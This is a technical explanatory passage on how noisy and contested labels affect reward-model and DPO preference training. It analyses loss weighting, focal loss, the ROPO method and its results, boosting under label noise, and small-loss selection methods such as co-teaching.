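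How far the reversal goes depends on when the trainer sets the weights. If the trainer updates them continuously, the model stops at a tie between A and B. As soon as it begins to favour B, the labels for A become the ones it gets wrong and receive the extra weight, which pushes it back. The model can go past the tie only if the weights come from an earlier model or a different one.

Selection by signed margin is an extreme case. If the selecting model gives A a probability of 0.9, every pair labelled A has a margin of +2.2 and every pair labelled B has a margin of −2.2. Keeping the tenth of the data with the smallest margins would then keep all 100 labels for B and none of the 900 for A. Resampling past mistakes builds up weight more slowly. If the weight is 1 + (number of mistakes so far), a label needs eight mistakes to reach a weight of 9, which takes at least eight passes over the data,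 more than most preference training makes.

### Which weights change the best prediction

The reversal happens because the weight depends on the label. Consider one kind of pair, and let q be the share of its labels that favour A and p the model's probability for A. If a trainer gives every such pair a weight w, whatever its label, the average loss is

w [ −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

The weight multiplies the whole expression, so it does not move the minimum. The best prediction is still p = q.

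Now let labels for A have weight w_A and labels for B have weight w_B. The average loss becomes

−q w_A log p − (1 − q) w_B log(1 − p)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (w_A / w_B) × q / (1 − q)

Weighting multiplies the odds of A over B by w_A / w_B, the ratio of the weights on labels for A and labels for B, so the model's best score difference between A and B moves by log(w_A / w_B). If labels for B have nine times the weight, the difference moves by about −2.2, which exactly cancels a 90% preference for A.

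Training loss, held-out loss, signed margin and the number of past mistakes depend on the label, while the absolute margin and the entropy of the model's prediction depend only on the prompt and the responses.

The rating gap is harder to classify, because the ratings often determine the label. Suppose a judge rates A one point higher than B on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of one point across repeated judgements. The judge will prefer B 16% of the time. But among judgements with a gap below 0.5 in either direction, B wins 38% of the time, because judgements that go against the judge's usual preference tend to have small gaps. Upweighting small gaps therefore favours the minority label too, although in this example it cannot reverse the majority. Calculating the gap from a separate set of ratings would avoid the problem.

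The result for label-independent weights holds for a model flexible enough to fit each kind of pair separately. A less flexible model has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and any weighting affects which pairs it fits. Hu and colleagues selected images by the entropy of the network's prediction, which ignores the label. With half the labels randomised, selection by entropy reached the target error twice as fast as ordinary training, while selection by loss was at best 1.5 times as fast. But when they replaced half the images with random pixels, selection by entropy did slightly worse than selection by loss. By the same reasoning, upweighting pairs with a small absolute margin should avoid favouring wrong labels but could still waste training on pairs whose labels are nearly random.

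The gradient of the ordinary loss also contains a factor that depends on the label, one minus the probability the model gives that label, yet the loss's best prediction is still p = q. At p = 0.9, each of the 900 labels for A contributes 0.1 to the gradient, and each of the 100 labels for B contributes 0.9 in the opposite direction. Both totals are 90, so the model stays at p = 0.9. Each minority label already has nine times the effect of a majority label, and any extra emphasis on the minority labels would make the totals unequal.

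#### The optimum under focal loss

Differentiating the focal loss with respect to the margin gives the strength of a label's pull, with p as the probability of that label:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ [ (1 − p) − γ p log p ]

If p is now the probability of A, the labels for A pull with total strength q g(p) and the labels for B with (1 − q) g(1 − p). The two balance when

q / (1 − q) = g(1 − p) / g(p)

With γ = 0 this reduces to p = q. With γ = 2, the solutions are:

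| Share of labels for A | Best prediction, ordinary loss | Best prediction, focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Focal loss can weaken a majority but never reverses it, because at p = 0.5 both labels have the same factor and the more common one pulls the prediction to its side. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the loss preserves the order of the options for any γ, and that with two options it understates the majority unless the split is even or unanimous. The paper also gives a formula, equivalent to the balance above, for recovering the true share from the prediction. In its experiments on real images, applying this formula sometimes made the probabilities less accurate, because large networks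 trained on limited data tend to be overconfident and focal loss had partly offset this.

A reward model trained with focal loss should therefore still rank most pairs correctly, but with margins too small for how strongly people agree. When annotators split 90/10, the margin that minimises the loss falls from 2.2 to 0.8.

### ROPO: less weight when model and label conflict strongly

Liang, Chen and colleagues designed ROPO (robust preference optimization) to do the opposite. Their work combines a theory of how label errors affect DPO with a new loss and a filter.

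#### The theory

In the theory, Liang and colleagues assume that each label is flipped at random with the same probability η, below one half. Let P* be the probability that an annotator prefers A before any flips. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and one did. The best prediction under the DPO loss is therefore

P*(1 − η) + (1 − P*)η

which differs from P* by 2η|P* − 1/2|. With 30% flips, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54. The shift is largest for clear preferences and disappears at an even split.

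Label noise never shifts a preference probability across one half, so with unlimited data DPO would still rank every pair correctly, although Liang and colleagues conclude that it does not tolerate noise. In practice, though, the noise makes the majority harder to detect. With 40% of labels flipped, a 60/40 preference looks like 52/48, and finding the majority takes roughly 25 times as many labels.

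Their second theorem is about whether loss can separate wrong labels from right ones. It compares a correctly labelled pair with a flipped one. To guarantee that the flipped pair has the higher DPO loss, the model's probabilities must be within δ of their optimum under noise, where

δ < (1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the correct labels on the two pairs. With η = 30% and both probabilities at 60%, δ must be below 4 percentage points. The reason is that the best model gives the correct label a probability of 0.54 and the flipped label 0.46. The gap is 8 points, and an error of 4 points on each pair can close it. This is a demanding condition for a model partway through training. For clearer preferences it is much easier to meet. With 10% flips and probabilities of 95%, the limit is 36 points.

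The theorem counts a label as correct only if it agrees with the majority, so on contested pairs it treats honest minority preferences as errors. If 60% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B, and 30% of labels are flipped by mistake, then 46 of every 100 labels will favour B. Of these, 28 are honest minority preferences and 18 are flipped votes for A. Even a perfect model would give all 46 the same loss, so a filter based on loss could not separate them, and removing them all would discard more honest preferences than errors.

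#### The loss and the filter

ROPO replaces the DPO gradient factor σ(−m) with

4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × [1 + α σ(m)]

where α, set to 14 in the main experiments, controls how cautious the weighting is. The factor peaks near a margin of zero and falls when the model contradicts the label strongly.

| Model margin m | DPO factor | ROPO factor (α = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
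| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The corresponding loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss and a second term, σ(−m), which has α times the weight of the first and equals one minus the model's probability for the label. Averaged over many labels, this second term is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at p = 1 if A has the majority and at p = 0 if B does. Random flips change the steepness of the line but not its direction, which is why the term tolerates them. The term is also higher for a flipped label than for a correct one as long as the model is within 50 points of the optimum, compared with 4 points in the DPO example.

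ROPO tolerates wrong labels because its second term ignores the size of the majority. Under that term alone, a 51/49 split and a unanimous vote lead to the same prediction. With the DPO term included and α = 14, a 60/40 split leads to a prediction of 0.89 and a 75/25 split to 0.97. ROPO therefore protects the majority from wrong labels by overriding minority preferences. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

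*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* defends losses of this kind by proving that a reward which ranks responses correctly is enough to improve the language model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. This is a good argument where labels are wrong, but a contested pair may have no single correct ranking.

After a round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains again. To avoid losing the prompts, it generates three new responses to each discarded prompt and pairs each one with both original responses. It labels the original as better in all six pairs, without checking that it is, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

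#### Results with artificial noise

Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 compared the dialogue models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the summaries with the preferred summaries in the TL;DR dataset. The win rates were:

| Model and dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
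|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | DPO | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | ROPO | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
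| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | ROPO | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca Comparison | DPO | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca Comparison | ROPO | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2, TL;DR | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2, TL;DR | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

ROPO lost at most about 3 points at 40% flips, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. Longer training widened the gap. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. ROPO's loss was also better at identifying errors. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had flipped labels, compared with 34% for DPO.

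These results are for the whole method, which also filters pairs and adds new ones. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With the filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With the filter and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

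The first two rows are the closest test of the weighting itself. Giving less weight to strong conflicts gained 3.7 points with 40% of labels flipped and lost 1.4 points with no added flips. This fits the contamination argument, because with fewer wrong labels, more of the conflicts are pairs the model still needs to learn. Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part, but changing the loss added about twice as much at both noise levels.

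But the differences are small. The test has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Also, the DPO figure without added flips comes from another team's published model.

The biggest gains, on TL;DR, are harder to interpret. ROPO was 16 points ahead with Mistral before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of noise in the original data, but the new pairs could also explain the lead, and the breakdown by component covers only UltraFeedback.

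### Random flips and real errors

Both the contamination calculation and the ROPO theory treat errors as random, but annotators and models make more mistakes when the responses are close in quality.

The share of conflicts that are label errors changes little when wrong labels and model mistakes are concentrated on pairs with close responses. Suppose that on half the pairs, 2% of labels are wrong and the model is 95% accurate, while on the other half, where the responses are close, 18% of labels are wrong and the model is 65% accurate. Overall, 10% of labels are still wrong and the model is still 80% accurate. Label errors make up 29% of the conflicts, compared with 31% when both rates are the same on all pairs.

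Whether annotators err mainly on close pairs matters more for methods that select the pairs with the highest losses. A wrong label on a close pair has only a moderately high loss, because the model is unsure about both responses. Under the theory above, with a 60/40 preference and 30% flips, the average loss is 0.62 for the majority label and 0.78 for the minority label. If annotators erred only on close pairs, the most negative margins would mostly come from other causes, such as the model's own mistakes. That does not seem to be the case in HH-RLHF, at least, where GPT-4 disagreed with the original labels most often at the most negative margins.

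Gao, Alon and Metzler compared random and clustered errors directly. They trained a large reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to label pairs of responses from a smaller language model. They then added three kinds of error:

- random flips
- "stochastic" errors, where the chance of a wrong label rises as the two scores get closer
- "Gaussian" errors, where the labels come from scores with random noise added.

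At the same noise rate, all three types of noise did similar harm to a model trained with DPO, so random flips seem a reasonable way to estimate how much damage errors do. Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

Tests with random label flips are a poor guide to which remedy will work. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried dropping pairs with close scores, keeping only those where the reward model gave the better response a probability above 0.8. This removed over half the data. It improved results for stochastic and Gaussian errors at every noise rate, but did not help with random flips, which are just as common among the remaining pairs. These were ideal conditions, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels. In the published version of ROPO,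 Liang and colleagues report that the method also beat its competitors under four kinds of noise they describe as more practical.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single noise rate with a separate flip probability ε for each pair, estimated from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the size of the model's margin. The formula for the shift stays the same, with ε in place of η, but ε can exceed one half.

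In that case, most of the labels are wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators believe the fluent answer that February 1900 had 29 days. The model learns their mistake, so the correct labels conflict with what it has learned. Giving those labels more than 2.3 times the weight of the others would teach the model the right answer, while the second term in ROPO's loss would push it towards the wrong one. Weighting by error favours whichever label is in the minority among pairs the model cannot tell apart. It therefore amplifies errors when annotators are usually right and corrects them when annotators share a misconception.

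*PLC-DPO* (2026) raises a different objection to ROPO and similar methods. It argues that most of them deal with labels that are either right or flipped, and make little allowance for pairs that carry no information about preference. If two responses are equally good, neither label is an error, but the ROPO loss gives the pair close to the maximum weight because its weighting factor peaks where the model is undecided.

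## What does boosting show about emphasis on hard examples when labels are noisy?

Boosting combines many crude rules into one accurate classifier, training each new rule with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Researchers have tested it on mislabelled data since the 1990s, with mostly discouraging results. In experiments, boosting loses its lead over simpler methods when a few per cent of the labels are wrong, and on some specially built datasets it then does no better than guessing. But boosting uses different models from preference training and trains for much longer, which limits how far these results carry over.

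### How AdaBoost moves weight onto mistakes

AdaBoost is the best-known boosting algorithm. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe a version for examples labelled +1 or −1. Every example starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

- Train a simple rule on the weighted examples, and add up the weights of those it gets wrong. This total is the weighted error, ε.
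- Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate rules count for more.
- Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α and every other weight by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules. The third step amounts to dividing the weight of each misclassified example by 2ε and the weight of each correctly classified one by 2(1 − ε). So after each round, the examples that the latest rule got wrong hold exactly half of the total weight, however few they are.

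Suppose there are ten examples, numbered 0 to 9, and only number 0 has a wrong label. Suppose also that the first three rules boosting learns all contradict that label, as good rules should, and that each rule also misclassifies two correctly labeled examples.

| Round | Labels the rule contradicts | Weighted error ε | Vote α | Weight of example 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.10 |
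| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 4 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 6 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

After three rounds, the vote is correct on all ten examples, because whenever one rule makes a real mistake, the other two outvote it. But AdaBoost counts the mislabelled example 0 as an error and has given it 36% of the weight. A fourth rule like the first three, contradicting labels 0, 7 and 8, would have a weighted error of 0.44. The rule in the last row has a weighted error of 0.38, so a learner that minimises weighted error chooses it. That rule agrees with the wrong label and contradicts four correct ones, so it is wrong on half of the examples. Adding its vote makes the classifier wrong on examples 1 and 2, and the classifier still contradicts the wrong label on example 0.

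AdaBoost's weights follow from the loss e^(−m), where the margin m is the total vote for the label minus the total vote against it. An example with a margin of −4 gets 55 times the weight of one with a margin of zero. The ratio is about two under the ordinary reward-model loss.

Freund and Schapire prove that AdaBoost's training error falls exponentially fast as long as each rule it combines does better than chance by some fixed amount. This guarantee applies to all the training labels, including any wrong ones. In early experiments on fairly clean data, fitting the training labels this closely did little harm, and test error sometimes kept falling long after training error had reached zero. But Freund and Schapire warn that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise.

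### AdaBoost against methods that ignore mistakes

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) measured how much label noise it takes to harm boosting. He compared AdaBoost, with up to 100 trees, with two methods that each build 200 trees without using earlier trees' errors. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Randomization trains every tree on all the data but chooses each split at random from the 20 best.

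Without added noise, AdaBoost did significantly better than bagging on 8 of 33 datasets and significantly worse on one. Dietterich then took nine of the datasets and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties on these nine.

| Added label noise | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
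| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

With 5% of labels wrong, bagging was already ahead of AdaBoost. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than a single decision tree on six of the nine datasets, while bagging did better than a single tree on seven and worse on none. Dietterich warns that the statistical test used for most of these comparisons too often finds differences that aren't real, and he chose the datasets because the methods already differed on them. Neither problem would explain why bagging overtakes AdaBoost as noise rises.

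Dietterich also tracked the weights on one dataset, called "sick", in which 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. These examples quickly came to hold half of the total weight, so a wrong label weighed four times as much as a correct one on average. By the calculation given earlier, a factor of four is exactly what makes a 20% minority balance an 80% majority. At that point the weighted data have little left to teach about the general pattern, and a new tree mostly learns which examples happen to be mislabelled. The results fit this account, since many of the individual trees had error rates near 45%. (Noise also affected the test labels, so a perfect tree would have scored 20%.)

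Bagging may do better because each random sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so the wrong labels left out differ from tree to tree. This makes the trees more varied and their combined vote more reliable. Dietterich proposed a similar explanation but did not test it.

### A proof that gentler weights are not enough

AdaBoost's exponential weights seemed the obvious cause of its sensitivity to noisy labels, and later boosters used less extreme weights. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, which is the same function of the margin as the reward-model loss. MadaBoost gives all misclassified examples the same weight, however negative their margins. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010; theorem first published in 2008) proves that such changes do not remove the problem.

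The theorem covers every loss that is convex and has a continuous slope, never rises as the margin grows, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. The exponential, logistic and MadaBoost losses all qualify. For any such loss and any noise rate above 0 and below one half, there is a set of four examples for which two things are true:

- Some linear rule classifies all four correctly with a margin of γ, where γ is greater than zero.
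- If each label flips independently at the given noise rate, the linear rule with the lowest average loss misclassifies two of the four.

More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the exact proportion of flipped labels. Stopping early does not always help either, because Long and Servedio show that rotating the examples can let the booster reach the bad rule in its first round. They use a second dataset to show that limiting the total size of the votes can still leave an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%. However, they choose each dataset to suit the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem does not imply that noise ruins boosting on every dataset.

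#### The four examples

Each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the rule predicts +1 when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. All four examples have the true label +1, and the rule with weights (1, 0) classifies them all correctly. With the logistic loss, γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped, weights of about (2.92, 3.54) give the lowest average loss.

| Example | Copies | Long and Servedio's name | Score | Probability of +1 |
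|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | large margin | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | puller | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | penalizer | −0.03 | 0.49 |

The trouble begins with the large-margin example, which is the easiest. Since 10% of labels are flipped, the loss on each example is lowest at a probability of 0.9, which is a score of 2.2. To reach that score on the other examples through w₁ alone, the rule would need a w₁ of 44. The large-margin example would then also score 44, and each of its flipped copies would have a loss of 44. These flipped copies keep w₁ at about 3, which by itself would give the other examples probabilities close to 0.5.

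The rule can lower its loss further only by raising w₂. Each increase of 1 in w₂ adds 0.25 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.05 from each penalizer's score. The total loss keeps falling until w₂ has passed w₁, and by then the penalizers' scores are negative. The rule therefore misclassifies both penalizers, and its accuracy on the clean labels is 50%.

With γ = 0.01, the best weights are about (2.3, 18.8), and they narrowly misclassify the penalizers, with a probability of 0.46 for the correct label. With γ = 0.1, the best rule classifies all four examples correctly. The failure therefore requires some correctly labelled examples to be much closer to the decision boundary than the easy ones.

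Long and Servedio also ran a larger version with 4,000 examples, each with 21 two-valued features. A majority vote of the features gets every clean label right. With 10% of labels flipped, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, which weight hard examples less heavily than AdaBoost does, had lower error, but not by much.

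### Boosters that give up on some examples

The theorem does not cover non-convex losses, which can flatten out so that a very negative margin adds little more loss than a slightly negative one. Freund designed BrownBoost on this principle. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested it alongside a variant called RobustBoost.

BrownBoost has a clock, t, that runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Its loss depends on both the margin and the time left, and the slope of the loss gives each example a weight proportional to

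exp( −[m + c(1 − t)]² / [2(1 − t)] )

where c is a positive constant. This is a bell curve centred on a negative margin. As time runs out, the curve narrows and its centre moves towards zero. An example that is far behind keeps some weight early on, while there is still time to correct it, and later loses almost all of it. The table compares the weights for c = 2, with BrownBoost's largest weight set to 1 at each stage.

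| Margin | AdaBoost | Logistic loss | BrownBoost at t = 0 | BrownBoost at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.14 | almost 0 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| +2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

ROPO and FocalPO likewise reduce the weight of preference pairs that the model strongly contradicts, though without a clock.

Cheamanunkul and colleagues used data with the same 21-feature design, with 1,600 training examples and 200 boosting rounds. They measured test error against the true labels and averaged it over ten runs. Their version of LogitBoost is called LogLossBoost.

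| Flipped labels | AdaBoost | LogLossBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

The convex losses did much better when the margin between the classes was wider. With 10% of labels flipped, LogLossBoost's error fell to 0%, compared with 1% for BrownBoost. With 30% flipped, it fell to 11%, compared with 4% for BrownBoost. The logistic loss can tolerate some noise when few correctly labelled examples are close to the boundary between the classes.

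BrownBoost's user must set a target for roughly what fraction of examples to give up on. With 20% of labels flipped, a target of 22% led to no errors on the clean training labels, while a target of 18% led to 34%. Cheamanunkul and colleagues avoided guessing by starting the target at zero and raising it whenever training stalled, and the results in the table come from this version. Preference data would need a similar procedure because estimates of its noise rate vary so widely.

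The experiment could not measure the harm of giving up on correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn. A simple rule fits every correct label in this dataset, so a classifier needs to disagree only with the wrong ones. Real preference data also contain difficult pairs with correct labels, and BrownBoost would give up on any that it had not learned in time.

Removing the emphasis altogether can also produce a bad classifier. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, studied the loss 1 − m, which gives every example the same weight whatever its margin m. If the size of the linear rule's weights is limited, random label flips do not change the best rule for this loss, but that rule can be useless even with clean labels. Take the examples (1, 0) and (0.05, 0.999), plus two copies of (0.05, −0.1), all labelled +1. The best rule points in the direction of their average,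 (0.29, 0.20), and gives the two copies a score just below zero. It therefore misclassifies half of the examples, although a rule that used only the first feature would get them all right. This happens because raising the margin of an easy example lowers the loss as much as raising the margin of a misclassified one by the same amount. Long and Servedio regard extra weight on misclassified examples as essential to AdaBoost's success.

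### Richer models escape the theorem

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from the linear rule, not the loss. Considered separately, each of the four examples has its lowest logistic loss at a probability of 0.9, which is correct. AdaBoost's exponential loss is also lowest at a score whose sign matches the majority label. But a linear rule with two weights cannot give all three distinct points a probability of 0.9, so it fits some worse in order to fit others better.

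To test this, Mansour and colleagues built a booster that keeps the convex loss and the usual boosting steps but can produce several kinds of model. Its accuracy fell to 50% when it built linear rules for the four examples and γ was small enough, but it reached the best possible predictions when it built decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. They also proved that if the loss is symmetric, as the logistic loss is, and the noise rate is below one half, noise does not change which label a tree's leaves predict.

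The four examples all have the same label, so a tree can predict 0.9 everywhere without any splits, and a linear rule with an added constant can do the same. The argument doesn't depend on the shared label, though. If each example also has a mirror image with both features and the label reversed, a constant no longer helps the linear rule, while a tree needs only one split. Long and Servedio themselves pointed out that some boosters using a different kind of model tolerate random noise. Mansour and colleagues complain that later papers usually left this out and blamed convex losses in general.

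The proof is limited by its assumption that the training data cover every possible input, so that each leaf of the tree contains the expected proportion of wrong labels. With 20% noise, the chance that most labels in a leaf are wrong is only 0.04% for a leaf with 25 examples, but 10% for a leaf with three and 20% for a leaf with one. Dietterich's boosted classifiers combined the votes of whole decision trees, which made them far more flexible than a two-weight rule, but wrong labels still damaged them badly. A more flexible model can memorise wrong labels, even though it no longer has to misclassify correctly labelled examples to fit them.

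### What carries over to preference training

A reward model closely matches the theorem's setting when its developer freezes a language model and trains only the final layer, which turns the model's features into a score. The model margin is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features, and the loss is logistic. Adding a constant term to the score would not change the margin, because the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

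The four examples can stand for four preference pairs. Let x₁ be how much more accurate the better response is, and x₂ how much longer it is. In the first pair, the better response is far more accurate and the lengths are equal. In the second, it is slightly more accurate and clearly longer. In the other two, it is slightly more accurate and slightly shorter. Annotators care only about accuracy, but 10% of their labels are mistakes. The best-fitting reward model gives length more weight than accuracy and prefers the worse response in the last two pairs, even under the ordinary loss with no deliberate upweighting. Mistakes on the first pair alone would be enough to cause this, although that pair is the easiest to judge.

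Reward-model training and DPO usually update much more of the network than the final layer. The model can then change its features, for instance to represent small differences in accuracy more strongly, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against training language models with the logistic loss. Memorisation of wrong labels, as in Dietterich's experiments, is a more relevant danger.

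Short training reduces that danger. AdaBoost compounds its weights over many rounds. If every rule had a weighted error of 0.3, an example misclassified in ten straight rounds would end up with about 4,800 times the weight of one classified correctly in all ten. Preference training makes too few passes over the data for resampling past mistakes to build up such large weights.

However, a trainer who uses an already trained model to select or weight pairs can apply strong emphasis from the first step. AdaBoost also keeps its earlier rules, which learned from more evenly weighted data and can outvote a later rule that has fitted wrong labels. A language model trained only on the pairs with the lowest signed margins lacks this safeguard, because the model that selected those pairs takes no part in the final answer.

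## Does small-loss selection remove the errors or the difficult cases?

Small-loss selection does the opposite of weighting by error. It trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss, assuming that their labels are correct. ROPO's filter works this way, as does Selective DPO, which the next section covers. The method removes both wrongly labelled examples and difficult but correctly labelled ones. It usually helps when researchers have flipped labels at random, but in one controlled study a loss cut-off discarded nearly all of the difficult examples.

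### Networks fit regular examples first

Small-loss selection relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), with random ones. Accuracy on separate validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they memorised the random ones. For part of training, therefore, a wrongly labelled image tends to have a high loss because the network has not yet memorised its label. The peak was lower on noisier data, so the wrong labels did some harm even before the networks memorised them.

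But a correctly labelled example can also be irregular. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts for a single pass over correctly labelled data. The networks got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. The images they kept getting wrong are difficult but correctly labelled, and their loss after one pass is high, just as it would be if their labels were wrong.

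Preference training makes few passes over the data, so memorisation hides fewer errors than it does in image classification. On the first pass, a model cannot have memorised a pair's label before its loss is measured. The start of DPO training is more of a problem, because all pairs begin with the same loss and the first selections would be arbitrary.

### Co-teaching

The best-known method of this kind comes from Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of examples:

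- Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
- Each selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
- Each then updates its weights using the examples that the other network selected.

The share of the batch that each network keeps in epoch T, meaning the T-th pass over the data, is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. With 45% of labels wrong, the networks start by keeping nearly everything. After ten epochs they keep 55%, or about 70 images from each batch of 128, and training continues to epoch 200. The schedule is meant to let the networks learn the general pattern from all the data, then drop the wrong labels before memorising them.

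The experiments use two kinds of artificial noise. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes, while pair noise moves them all to one other class. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, the correct label is about nine times as common as any wrong one. With 45% pair noise, 55% of labels are correct and the other 45% all name the same wrong class. A preference label has only two possible values, so flipping it always resembles pair noise.

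The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over the last ten epochs. In the middle column, a single network selects low-loss examples for itself, using a version of the MentorNet method.

| Dataset | Noise | Ordinary training | One network selects | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
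| MNIST | 45% pair | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% pair | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% symmetric | 47.6% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% symmetric | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% pair | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

These results are from 2018 and used small networks, and later methods have improved on them. Even among the methods tested then, co-teaching was not always the best choice. With 20% symmetric noise, a method that estimates the flip probabilities and corrects the loss for them did better on all three datasets, reaching 61.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but that method failed completely under 45% pair noise.

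The method uses two networks because a single network reinforces its own mistakes. If it wrongly selects a mislabelled image, it trains on that label, which lowers the image's loss and makes the network more likely to select it again. A second network with different weights may give the same image a high loss and leave it out. The benefit was largest on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, at 14 points. But the exchange only helps with mistakes that the networks don't share. Both learn from the same data, so they will tend to have high losses on the same examples and to favour the same majority.

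Han and colleagues also tested Decoupling, which emphasises uncertain examples by training two networks only on those where their predictions differ. The selected examples were no cleaner than the dataset as a whole, as expected, since the selection rule ignores the label. With 45% pair noise on CIFAR-10, Decoupling reached 48.8% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training.

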